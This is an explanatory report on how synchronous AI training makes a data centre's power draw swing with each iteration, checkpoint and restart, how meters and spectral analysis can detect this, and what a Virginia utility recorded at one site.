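# Electrical load patterns of synchronous AI training compared with ordinary facility loads

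## What is synchronous training, and what does an electricity meter record?

Synchronous training is the usual way of building a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. Thousands of processors work on the same model, each with its own share of the data, and all of them finish a step and exchange results before any starts the next. Because they compute and pause together, the data centre's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle, often about once a second. In most other buildings, machines switch on and off at different times, so the changes in their power use partly cancel. Whether an outsider can recognise the training cycle depends on how often the instruments where the power line enters the site take readings. Some take many readings a second, but an ordinary billing meter may produce only one every 15 minutes or every hour.

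### Power, energy and GPUs

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts (W). A thousand watts make a kilowatt (kW), and a thousand kilowatts make a megawatt (MW). Energy is power added up over time. *Measuring electricity*, a primer from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40 W bulb that uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours, in five hours. A data centre that draws 8 MW for a quarter of an hour uses 2 megawatt-hours. It would use the same amount if it drew 16 MW for half of that time and nothing for the rest, so a meter that records only the total energy for the quarter-hour gives the same reading in both cases.

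The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images quickly. A GPU contains thousands of small cores that calculate in parallel. Stanford HAI's *What is a Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)?* explains that this suits it to multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). Training a neural network consists largely of such multiplication. Data centres mount GPUs in racks, cabinets about the size of a wardrobe. NVIDIA, the largest maker, puts 72 GPUs in one rack of its Vera Rubin generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* reports that a rack of the previous generation drew up to about 120 kW, so a hundred such racks would need up to about 12 MW, excluding cooling.

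AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had about 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a single GPU could train it. Recent models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and one training job can occupy more than a hundred thousand GPUs. These figures come from *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), an engineering paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA and one of the fullest public accounts of how training uses power.

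### One iteration, step by step

The simplest way to spread a run over many GPUs, called data parallelism, is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different portion of the data. The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so developers also divide the model, either by splitting the arithmetic inside each layer or by placing different layers on different GPUs. Each copy then occupies a group of GPUs, but the rhythm of the run stays much the same.

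Training proceeds in iterations, each using one small batch of the data. An iteration begins with the forward pass, in which every GPU runs its portion of the batch through the network layer by layer to produce predictions. A formula called the loss function then measures how wrong those predictions are.

The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse order. For each parameter, it computes a gradient, a number that gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them as needed during the backward pass. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) therefore models this recomputation as a separate phase with its own power level.

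Each GPU now has gradients for only the data it received. The GPUs then combine their gradients, usually through an operation called all-reduce, which adds up or averages them across all the GPUs and gives each GPU the same result. For example, if four copies of a model have gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 for the same parameter, averaging them with all-reduce leaves each copy with 0.2.

Finally, each GPU updates its copy of the parameter by moving it a small step against the gradient. In the simplest version of the method, with a gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01, each GPU subtracts 0.002. The copies stay identical because they started out identical and every GPU subtracts the same amount. If one GPU went ahead with only three of the four gradients, its copy would begin to differ from the rest, so the software does not let any GPU start the next iteration until all have finished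 the exchange.

An iteration therefore lasts as long as the computing plus the exchange, and *When Scaling Fails* (2026), a study of training networks, notes that the slowest participant sets the pace. If 9,999 GPUs finish computing in half a second and one takes 0.6 seconds, the 9,999 wait for a tenth of a second. The iteration frequency is the number of iterations per second, measured in hertz (Hz). It depends on the model size, batch size, hardware and network. Choukse and colleagues give a range from once a second or faster to once every tens of seconds.

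While a GPU multiplies matrices, it runs near the highest power its cooling is designed for. During the exchange, its arithmetic cores have little work and its power draw falls, in some cases close to the idle level. The share of each iteration spent in each phase depends on the type of model. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that dense models spend well over half of each iteration computing, while mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one piece of data, can spend more than half of it communicating.

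One GPU's power swings would not matter outside the building, but the swings of thousands of GPUs running in step add up. If 10,000 GPUs each draw 1,000 W while computing and 600 W while exchanging data, their combined draw alternates between 10 MW and 6 MW, ignoring other loads on the site. That is a swing of 4 MW, or 2 MW either side of the average. If the same GPUs ran through the same cycle at unrelated times, most of the variation would cancel, because independent fluctuations grow only with the square root of their number. The total would typically stray from its 8 MW average by about 20 kW, a hundredth of the 2 MW deviation when they run in step. Cloud data centres are closer to this second case. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power of training clusters, they run tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs with staggered starts, and their total draw changes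 slowly, over minutes or hours.

Developers try to shorten the pause by having each GPU start sending the gradients of some layers while it is still calculating those of others, so that part of the exchange overlaps with the calculation. Choukse and colleagues write that most data-parallel training still has a significant synchronising step at the end of each iteration. Asynchronous methods, in which GPUs proceed with slightly outdated parameters, would remove the shared pause but make the training less accurate or less likely to settle on a good result.

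Checkpoints cause a second, slower interruption. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state, which includes the parameters and sometimes the running quantities that the update rule needs. In a job of this size, hardware fails too often to start again from the beginning each time. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the job loses at most about ten minutes of work per failure, plus the time to restart. While the system writes the copy to storage, the GPUs are again partly or wholly idle, so the power can fall for longer than in an ordinary exchange. Restarts and faults cause similar dips at less predictable times.

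### What a meter does with a fast cycle

Electricity meters are usually mounted outside a building, where the power line connects. The most important kind for billing is the interval meter, which records the total energy a customer uses in each period. Dividing that energy by the length of the period gives the average power. Businesses often pay for their peak demand as well as their energy. The Alberta Utilities Consumer Advocate's *Understanding small business demand meters* defines peak demand as the highest average power over any 15- or 30-minute window. If a site draws 10 MW for half of every second but averages 8 MW over every window, its billed peak is 8 MW.

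At the end of 2023, "advanced" meters, which record electricity use at least hourly, made up 76.8% of all US utility meters and 74.5% of industrial ones, according to the *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering*, an annual staff report from FERC, the federal energy regulator. The EIA describes models that record use as often as every 15 minutes.

The table shows invented readings for the imaginary site above, using three averaging windows. The site's load stays at 10 MW for half a second, drops to 6 MW for half a second, and repeats. Each meter records one reading per window.

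| Averaging window | Readings for the first second (MW) | Readings in 15 minutes | Highest and lowest reading (MW) |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 0.1 second | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 9,000 | 10 and 6 |
| 1 second | 8 | 900 | 8 and 8 |
| 15 minutes | none until the quarter-hour ends, then 8 | 1 | 8 and 8 |

The one-second meter's averaging window is 900 times shorter than the billing meter's, but it shows this cycle no better because every window contains exactly one high half and one low half. Reporting more often would not help if the window stayed the same. If a meter issued 20 readings a second and each was the mean of the preceding full second, all 20 would still be 8 MW. The averaging window and the reporting rate are separate properties of a meter, and either can make a fast cycle disappear from the readings.

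### Spectrum and aliasing

With short windows and frequent readings, the cycle is easy to see in the table. In a real record it is mixed with other loads, noise and slow drifts, so engineers look for it in the frequency spectrum. Any record of power over time can be rebuilt by adding together smooth waves of different frequencies, and the spectrum shows how strong each wave has to be. A slow change, such as cooling equipment working harder through a hot afternoon, appears at the low end. Irregular fluctuations spread over a broad range. A cycle that repeats steadily once a second produces a narrow peak at 1 Hz, called a spectral line. If the cycle switches abruptly between two levels, weaker lines also appear at multiples of 1 Hz, because it takes more than one smooth wave to reproduce the sharp corners.

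A longer record gives a finer spectrum. Five minutes of data can distinguish two steady cycles whose frequencies are about 0.003 Hz apart, while ten seconds of data can't separate cycles closer than about 0.1 Hz. This gain depends on a steady rhythm. A real training run can speed up or slow down, for example when one GPU overheats, which widens or shifts its line in the spectrum.

To capture a cycle, an instrument must take more than two readings per period. With exactly two, both could fall where the wave crosses its average, and the record would be flat. A 1 Hz cycle therefore requires more than two readings a second, and a 15-minute meter can capture only cycles longer than half an hour.

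Readings taken too infrequently may miss a cycle or show a slower one that does not exist. The second effect, called aliasing, also makes a wheel in a film seem to turn slowly backwards. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a simulation study of how to find training runs with a power meter, gives the example of a 0.9 Hz cycle sampled once a second. The load completes nine-tenths of a cycle between readings, so each reading falls a tenth of a cycle earlier in the cycle than the one before. The pattern of readings therefore repeats every ten seconds, and the record shows a 0.1 Hz cycle even though nothing on the site cycles at that rate.

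Averaging shrinks the false cycle but may not remove it. If the imaginary site ran at 0.9 Hz instead of 1 Hz, instantaneous readings once a second would jump between 10 and 6 MW every five seconds or so. One-second averages would alternate between about 7.8 and 8.2 MW over the same false ten-second cycle, because each window would cover only nine-tenths of a real cycle, and the missing tenth would fall sometimes in the high half and sometimes in the low. An analyst could not work out the true frequency from those readings alone, because cycles of 0.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.9 Hz can all produce the same once-a-second readings, and a fan or pump controller might really have a ten-second cycle. Engineers often place a filter before the sampler to keep out false cycles, but a filter that removes everything too fast for the sampler also removes the training cycle.

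Interest in such records comes partly from proposals for rules or treaties on large training runs. States would declare how they use their AI hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would also need a way to detect large undeclared uses. The inspectors' own meter, fixed to the supply cable outside the building, would provide evidence that does not depend on the operator's word.

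## What does a large training run do to a data centre's power draw?

A large training run keeps a data centre's power draw high for weeks, but the draw varies over shorter periods. Every few hours the job fails and restarts, so the draw drops and recovers. It also dips when the system saves a checkpoint, swings with each iteration, and fluctuates faster still while the GPUs compute. Most public measurements cover a few minutes of a large job or a few dozen GPUs. Figures for whole sites come mainly from the companies that run them or supply their equipment.

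### Weeks: a high plateau

Training keeps thousands of processors at or near rated power for several days to several months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a review of the engineering literature (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026). Hour by hour, such a run resembles a large, steady industrial load.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a single site, a Meta data centre with a power budget of 150 MW and about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Meta limited each GPU to 1,020 W, below its maximum of 1,200 W, because more GPUs running slightly slower do more work within the same budget. At that limit the GPUs alone would draw about 85 MW. Other processors, network switches, storage and cooling take much of the rest. The power used for cooling changes slowly with the weather,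 and in the summer of 2025 it sometimes exceeded what Meta had planned for.

Heat also affects training speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a language model trained on about 16,000 H100 GPUs, describes a daily variation of 1–2% in speed, which Meta attributed to higher midday temperatures.

A busy site may still draw much less than its equipment's rated power. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of AI jobs ten times a second at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. They used the recordings to simulate a year at a 10 MW colocation site, a data centre whose customers run their own jobs. Even with all of its roughly 2,840 servers occupied, the simulated site drew at most 7.3 MW, because the recorded jobs seldom brought a server to its maximum power. The load factor (average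 power divided by the highest power) was 0.81 when customers used 80% of the servers on average, and 0.39 when they used 20%. The site ran thousands of small jobs a day, and at moderate use its load rose after 8 a.m. as people submitted work. The load from a single run that filled the site need not follow this daily pattern.

### Hours: starts, failures and restarts

Because every GPU waits for all the others, one broken GPU can stop the whole job. Over 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, about one every 2.8 hours. Forty-seven were planned, for maintenance or changes to settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

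Most of the stops must have been short. Meta reports that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time, so the job lost fewer than 130 of its 1,296 hours, an average of under 17 minutes for each of the 466 interruptions. The GPUs probably spent part of that time running at full power to repeat work done since the last checkpoint. A 15-minute billing meter might record such a stop as one or two low readings.

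Smaller jobs fail less often, but the failure rate is not proportional to the number of GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. If every GPU were equally likely to fail, the larger Llama 3 job should have failed about every half hour. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week in a run on 480 GPUs, which is also far less often than the 1,024-GPU figure would suggest. The age of the equipment and the quality of its maintenance probably matter as much as the number of GPUs. ByteDance had more than 100 recoveries in a run of several weeks on over 10,000 GPUs, according to a summary in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

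When a job crashes, its GPUs fall towards idle power. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W for an idle H100 and an average peak of 696 W under a stress test. Power takes longer to recover than to fall because the software has to load the model and its data before training resumes. In the Vercellino team's tests of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of data), a 70-billion-parameter model took about three minutes to start up. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports two fairly flat levels of power during start-up, one while the programs launched and another while they prepared the GPUs. A crash and restart therefore tends to appear as a sudden drop in power, then a period of low power, then the regular training cycle.

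Meta's Llama 3 report puts the changes in power across the data centre at "on the order of tens of megawatts". The causes it lists include jobs starting or ending and pauses for checkpoints and communication. The figure seems high for Llama 3 alone, since a 600 W drop on each of 16,000 H100s would total 9.6 MW. But the report refers here to "tens of thousands of GPUs", and the servers around the GPUs also use less power when work stops.

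The operator can cause a step in power draw without any failure. At the newer Meta site, a controller lowers the GPUs' power limits when a piece of distribution equipment nears its capacity. In one experiment, Ardestani and colleagues reduced the permitted power and ran an extra heavy job for a minute. The controller cut average power by about 7% on the servers running less important jobs, and kept their GPUs capped for six minutes after the heavy job ended.

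### Minutes: checkpoints and tests

Wang and colleagues recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs, most of them on four GPUs, and measured each GPU's power about every 0.1 seconds. While the system saved a checkpoint, computing largely stopped and power fell to a flat level near that of an idle GPU. The dips came at regular intervals because the software saved after a fixed number of iterations, which was four in the standard set-up. A large run would save far less often, so the depth of these dips is a better guide to large runs than their spacing.

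A similar dip appears when a model is trained from scratch. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) includes a recording of one such run, in which power is steady during training and drops quickly whenever a checkpoint is saved. The model's developers say they have since improved their checkpointing. On large clusters, dips from checkpoints, restarts and faults occur every few minutes, according to *EasyRider*.

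Saving checkpoints in the background shortens the dip in power draw. The GPUs copy the model's state into the servers' ordinary memory and go back to training, while other processors write the copy to storage. If the copy takes two seconds and the write takes a minute, the GPUs pause for two seconds instead of a minute. A meter that averages over several minutes would then hardly register the checkpoint.

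Some runs also pause training at intervals to test the model. Vercellino and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 servers with a total of 64 GPUs. Power ranged from about 12 to 48 kW and varied most during the tests, when the model generated sample images in many small steps. The power range was narrower when they trained a language model on the same number of servers. A slow dip or burst in a site's power could therefore come from a test as well as a checkpoint.

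### Seconds: the swing with each iteration

The best-known public record of the iteration cycle is a trace that Choukse and colleagues published in August 2025. It covers about 200 seconds of a large job on racks of H100s, during which power moves between near the rated maximum and near idle. The trace plots power on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of in watts, so it shows the relative size of the swing but not its absolute size. Vercellino and colleagues object that the lack of absolute values and the short duration limit the trace's practical use.

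Choukse and colleagues report that the energy in the trace's spectrum lies mostly between 0.2 and 3 Hz, in cycles that last from a third of a second to five seconds. Engineers at Stanford used a trace based on the same figure to test the *EasyRider* equipment, and found that the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart, which produced a prominent peak near 0.045 Hz. The two descriptions are compatible, because a sharp-edged dip every 22 seconds produces spectral lines at all multiples of 0.045 Hz, and the 5th to 66th multiples lie between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Shorter iterations between the deep dips would add lines in the same range. A search for a single line near 1 Hz could miss the 22-second dips, which are one of the most regular features of this trace.

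Companies that build or run large clusters describe the same behaviour. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* compares one GPU's power to a square wave, which jumps between two levels. It states that the pattern also appears at the rack, the data centre and the grid connection, with swings of tens or even hundreds of megawatts, but its plots show single GPUs and a synthetic workload. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a cluster's power as repeating the pattern of a single server on a larger scale. Both companies were presenting their own remedies for the swings, so they had a reason to stress the problem. Ardestani and colleagues also report swings across the whole data centre when a single job occupies most of its GPUs.

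The drop in a whole site's power is less certain than the drop in a GPU's. *EasyRider* gives an 80% drop for an H100, and an example of a 50,000-GPU job whose power falls from 35 MW to 7 MW. That example allows 700 W per GPU, which is the chip's own rating and excludes the surrounding equipment, much of which keeps running during the pause. If the GPUs' 85 MW draw at the Meta site fell by 80% and everything else stayed constant, the site's draw would fall by 68 MW, or 45% of its 150 MW budget.

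Other estimates are higher. Mughees and colleagues write that a facility can fall from near full use towards an idle level of 20–25% within seconds. *Electrical considerations with large AI compute* (Bizo, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs could jump from 60–70 kW to more than 150 kW in the worst case. The reverse change, from 150 kW back to 60–70 kW, would be a fall of 53–60%. Bizo based the estimate on hardware specifications and information from equipment makers.

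Vercellino and colleagues directly tested, on a small scale, whether the swings add up. They ran the same language-model job on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers and calculated the standard deviation of the total power, which measures how far it typically is from its average. The standard deviation grew in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers had varied independently, eight times as many would have raised it only 2.8-fold. The calculation covers the whole job, including start-up and tests, so some of the shared variation comes from those slower events.

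### How the power of 20,000 GPUs adds up

Suppose 20,000 GPUs each alternate between 700 W and 100 W, roughly the rated and idle power of an H100. If they move in step, their total alternates between 14 MW and 2 MW, a swing of 12 MW. Losses in the power supplies make the swing larger at the grid connection. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes 90% efficient supplies, which would raise the swing to 13.3 MW.

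Now suppose the GPUs go through the same cycle at unrelated times. Each GPU's draw is always 300 W above or below its average of 400 W, so its standard deviation is 300 W. By the square-root rule for independent loads, the standard deviation of the total draw is 300 W × √20,000, or about 42 kW.

Real GPUs fall between these extremes. Correlation measures how closely two loads move together, from 0 for unrelated loads to 1 for loads in perfect step. If each pair among N GPUs has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is 300 W × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)).

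| Correlation between any two GPUs | Standard deviation of the total |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 42 kW |
| 0.01 | 0.6 MW |
| 0.25 | 3.0 MW |
| 1 | 6.0 MW |

Across 20,000 GPUs, a correlation of 0.01 between their power draws makes the variation in total power 14 times as large as it would be if they varied independently, though a correlation that small would be hard to notice in the records of two GPUs.

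Small timing differences between GPUs have little effect on the slow swings in total power. Bizo notes that no job spread over several racks is perfectly synchronous, and Ardestani and colleagues found that the power peaks of different GPUs and racks occur milliseconds apart. If the GPUs' timing were spread evenly over 10 milliseconds, a 1 Hz cycle in total power would lose about 0.02% of its height, and a 20 Hz cycle about 6%.

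### Faster ripple while the GPUs compute

Power also varies within the computing phase. Developers often divide each GPU's share of a batch into smaller pieces, called micro-batches, because the whole share would not fit into the GPU's memory. The GPU then runs a forward and a backward pass for each micro-batch before the final exchange. Wang and colleagues found that each forward pass produces a short interval of high power, and that the backward pass after it produces a longer interval of more variable power. In a typical layer, the backward pass needs two matrix multiplications, compared with one for the forward pass. If an iteration lasts two seconds and contains eight micro-batches, this alternation repeats about four times a second.

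GPUs that share a layer also exchange intermediate results during each pass, which can add a faster fluctuation in power draw. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) puts fluctuations inside the high-power phase at 5–30 Hz and calls such a load "bi-periodic". Mughees and colleagues put the time between communications at roughly 25–50 milliseconds, which corresponds to 20–40 Hz. Both are general ranges, not measurements from a named site.

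Power draw can spike when the computing phase starts. Choukse and colleagues explain that data-centre GPUs may exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds, as long as the average over a second stays within the rating. Bizo adds that this happens after a lull, when the chip has spare thermal allowance. The pause for communication therefore makes the next peak higher.

Much of the fast ripple may never reach the grid. A GPU's power can change within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the mains. A sudden change at the GPU therefore takes roughly 50 milliseconds to appear at the facility level. That delay would smooth out much of a 20 Hz ripple but leave a 1 Hz swing almost intact. According to the same review, nobody can confirm how real facilities behave at this level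 of detail without data that operators do not share. The recordings by Wang and colleagues cannot settle the matter either, because ten readings a second capture only cycles slower than 5 Hz and the sensors on some GPUs measure for only part of the time.

### What makes the swing smaller or less regular

GPUs pause only for the part of the exchange that does not overlap with computing. If an exchange takes 0.4 seconds and the GPUs keep computing for the first 0.3 seconds, they wait for only 0.1 seconds. Shortening the pause leaves the power swing just as deep, unless the pause becomes too short for the power supplies to follow, but it weakens the spectral line at the iteration frequency. For a square wave, the amplitude of that line is (2 × swing ÷ π) × sin(πd), where d is the share of each iteration that the GPUs spend at high power. The table applies this formula to the 20,000 GPUs whose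 combined draw swings by 12 MW.

| Share of iteration at high power | Average GPU power | Amplitude at the iteration frequency |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 8.0 MW | 7.6 MW |
| 80% | 11.6 MW | 4.5 MW |
| 95% | 13.4 MW | 1.2 MW |

Developers have a strong reason to move down this table, because GPUs do no useful work while they wait. Better overlap brings the site closer to a flat, high load, so a detector that relies on the spectral line has a weaker signal.

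Dividing a model's layers among groups of GPUs creates another kind of wait. At the start of an iteration, the group with the last layers waits for the first results, and near the end, the group with the first layers waits for gradients to come back. Engineers call these gaps pipeline bubbles. The Llama 3 report gives their length relative to the computing time as (P − 1) ÷ (V × M), where P is the number of groups, M is the number of micro-batches and V is the number of slices of the model that each group holds. With 16 groups, 32 micro-batches and one slice each, the ratio is 47%. With four slices each, it is 12%. Since the groups wait at different moments, the site's power would rise and fall in several smaller steps instead of one. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) lists pipeline bubbles, slow machines and communication among the reasons a job's power draw oscillates even when it runs normally.

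Slow machines make the cycle less regular. Meta's Llama 3 engineers found them hard to locate because the fault often looked like slow communication. When Ardestani and colleagues lowered the power limit of one server in a training job, the job's other servers also drew less power because they spent more time waiting.

If a slow GPU stretches each iteration from 1 second to 1.02 seconds, the spectral line moves from 1 Hz to about 0.98 Hz. A 200-second record can separate steady cycles 0.005 Hz apart, so a change of this size partway through would smear the line across several 0.005 Hz steps. Kimpson and colleagues simulate this effect by letting the iteration frequency wander and slowly return to its usual value. The daily change of 1–2% in Llama 3's training speed would move the line by a similar amount if the batch size stayed the same.

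### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning fits the pattern even less. Developers use it after the main training run, for example to improve a model's reasoning. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better kinds of answer more likely. Generating the answers can take most of the energy. According to *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), turning the open model Olmo 3 32B into a reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as turning it into one that follows instructions, largely because of the text it had to generate.

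Some developers use separate GPUs for writing answers and for training on them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that in the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, the GPUs that wrote answers drew about 600 W each on average. The GPUs that trained on those answers drew 130–220 W, because they had to wait for new answers to arrive. If the training GPUs alternated between 100 W and 700 W, as in the example above, they were computing only 5–20% of the time.

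With such a division the swing could be much smaller. If 16,000 of the 20,000 GPUs generate answers and 4,000 train, the training group can move the total by at most 2.4 MW, instead of 12 MW, on top of a load of about 9.6 MW from the others. The GPUs generating answers don't exchange gradients, and answers of different lengths end at different times, so their power is less likely to rise and fall together. Some rhythm may remain, though. Wang and colleagues found that when a server handles a fixed number of requests that start together and produce answers of similar length, its power repeats in a regular cycle as each group finishes and the next begins.

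Other developers use the same GPUs to generate answers and then to train on them. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports tests of one round of this process on 32 H100s. The GPUs generated answers, calculated the probability the model assigned to them, trained the model on them and copied the updated model back to the text-generation software, with waiting between the phases. The measurements are averages for each phase, which are too coarse to show how far power fell during the pauses. If a large site worked this way, all of its GPUs could again change power together. The slowest power cycle would last a whole round of generation and training, and its length would vary with the length of the answers.

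## What have grid companies measured where data centres connect?

Grid companies record the voltage and total current on the lines that feed a data centre, but not the jobs that run there. The fullest public account of such recordings comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, the state with the world's largest concentration of data centres. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (2026), Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, engineers at Dominion and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, traced a regular power swing to one data centre, measured its rhythm and followed its history over about a year. They did not establish what the computers were doing.

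### A swing on a Virginia power line

In July 2025, the power on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line in Dominion's territory was swinging by 10–15 MW. The line led to a small group of substations with no power plant among them, one of which fed a data centre rated at 100 MW. Power normally reached the group by two routes, but a line on one route had just gone out of service, so the other route was carrying the full load.

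Dominion's control room received repeated alarms that the remaining line had reached 90% of its thermal limit. The alarms came through SCADA, the system that typically collects grid readings every one to five seconds. They were intermittent because only some readings fell near the top of a swing.

Operators suspected instability because, with fewer lines in service, the voltage in an area responds more strongly to changes in load, and the controls of electronic equipment can then begin to oscillate. Dominion had already seen this happen at a data centre. Such an instability can grow until equipment trips. But if the data centre was simply using power in a regular rhythm, the outage had only made the rhythm easier to notice.

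The measurements came from digital fault recorders at the substations, which sampled the voltage and current waves 4,800 times a second and condensed the samples into phasors, which are estimates of the size and angle of each wave. An instrument that reports phasors is called a phasor measurement unit (PMU). Mishra and colleagues used 30 phasor readings a second, which is ample to capture a cycle lasting a few seconds.

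### From the line to one feed

The engineers first compared the spectrum of the line's power before and after the outage. After the outage, the spectrum had strong new peaks at 0.4 Hz and its multiples. The load was therefore repeating a pattern every 2.5 seconds, and the peaks at the multiples showed that this pattern was not a smooth wave.

They then separated active power from reactive power. Active power runs equipment and ends up as heat. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment in every cycle of the mains, and strongly affects voltage. Earlier oscillations in Dominion's grid had often involved voltage and reactive power, but this one was almost entirely in active power in ten minutes of data from the outage.

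To find the source, Mishra and colleagues calculated how strongly each line took part in the swing at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 Hz. Two feeds normally shared the data centre's load equally. The feed labelled Load 2 took a large part in the swing and Load 1 took none, because in July the site had temporarily moved its load from the first feed to the second.

This did not yet prove that Load 2 was the source, because the line supplying the whole area took part in the swings just as strongly. Only one supply route was left, so any swing at the data centre also had to pass along that line. The engineers therefore compared the timing of changes in power and voltage. They treated power as the cause and voltage as the effect, because the electronic converters in a data centre control the current they draw. At 0.4 and 0.8 Hz, the changes in power and voltage at Load 2 matched with the strength and timing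 expected of a source.

### The cycle was older than the outage

To check whether the outage had set off the cycle, Mishra and colleagues plotted spectrograms, which show how a spectrum changes over time, for all 24 hours of that day. The line's spectrum changed sharply when the outage occurred at about 18:05, but the same frequencies had been present earlier in the day at lower strength. The spectrogram of Load 2 showed no change at the outage.

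Two coincidences had misled the operators. The outage sent the whole swing down a single line, where it looked larger. The data centre's cycle had also paused shortly before the outage because of a change inside the site, so comparing the minutes just before and after the outage made the cycle seem new. The engineers write that an alarm based on the total fluctuation between 0 and 8 Hz would probably have been misleading too, because that total jumped when the line went out.

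They also checked whether the swing disturbed the nearest power plant, a 700 MW plant with four identical turbines, and found no meaningful trace of it in the plant's output. Beyond the single line, the swing divided among two large transformers and several other lines, and only a small part of it reached any one generator. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold for concern at sustained fluctuations of 1–2% of a generator's rated power. That is about 1.8–3.5 MW for one of these turbines, so the swing could have mattered if most of it had reached a single turbine.

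### A year of changing rhythms

Load 2 had been in service since June 2024, which gave the engineers about a year of data. At 30 readings a second, that is roughly 950 million readings for each signal. This was too many to analyse in full, so they used a database that also stores averaged, coarser versions of each record. The averaging removed fast detail but kept the frequencies below 1 Hz, where most of the activity was. The readings showed several distinct patterns, each lasting at least several days.

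| When it appeared | Main frequency | Length of one cycle | Behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mid-June to early September 2024 | 0.7 Hz | 1.4 s | Accompanied by slower fluctuations; never seen again |
| December 2024 | 0.2 Hz | 5 s | Frequency drifted continuously |
| 2025 | 0.2 Hz | 5 s | Frequency held steady |
| Nearly a year after the start, including July 2025 | 0.4 Hz | 2.5 s | The pattern behind the alarms |

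The 0.2 Hz pattern was the most common. Mishra and colleagues could not tell whether its drifting and steady forms had the same origin. The site's 0.7 Hz line, present in the summer of 2024, was gone a few months later, so a detector tuned to it would then have found nothing. They conclude that this load had no single "normal" behaviour for a utility to compare new readings with.

### What was the site computing?

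Training could plausibly explain the cycle. All three frequencies lie within the 0.2–3 Hz range where Choukse and colleagues found most of the energy in their training trace. The cycle also had sharp features, ran for days and sometimes changed frequency. If each H100's power dropped by 600 W during an exchange of results, a swing of 10–15 MW would require about 17,000–25,000 of them in step, which a 100 MW site could hold.

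None of this identifies the workload, because any large group of machines that works and pauses together could produce a similar record. Mishra and colleagues report no confirmation from the customer, and they don't describe checkpoint dips or crashes followed by slow restarts, which would have strengthened the case for training. The change from 5 seconds to 2.5 seconds could be due to a new job, a different batch size on the same job, or something unrelated to AI.

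The engineers consider talking to customers valuable but impractical for a utility with many data centres. According to a webinar by CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an international association of power engineers, a data centre's owner may not know the size of the model in training unless the model is the owner's own. It adds that changes to code, firmware or compilers (the programs that translate code into instructions for the chips) can alter the load. A site's load pattern could therefore change without new equipment or a new customer.

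### Recordings from known training sites

Among utility-industry sources, *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* has the best public recording from a site that was certainly training AI. It is a July 2025 white paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grids. Eubanks (2025) attached it to *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*, submitted as evidence to Missouri's utility regulator.

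The high-speed recording, obtained through a company called EdgeTunePower, covers a 50 MW block of a 200 MW AI data centre at the start of a training run. At its fastest, the block's demand changed by about 24 MW, nearly half its full power, in about a quarter of a second. That is a rate of 1.9 times its full power per second.

This 24 MW change is larger than the whole Dominion swing, but it does not indicate the size of the swing in an ordinary iteration. Close-up plots in NERC's white paper show the block moving between training and saving a checkpoint, which it could do in less than a second. The recording also shows about five minutes of irregular spikes up and down during training. The white paper does not give their frequency or their size in megawatts, but it quotes Google engineers who attribute similar spikes mostly to the iteration cycle.

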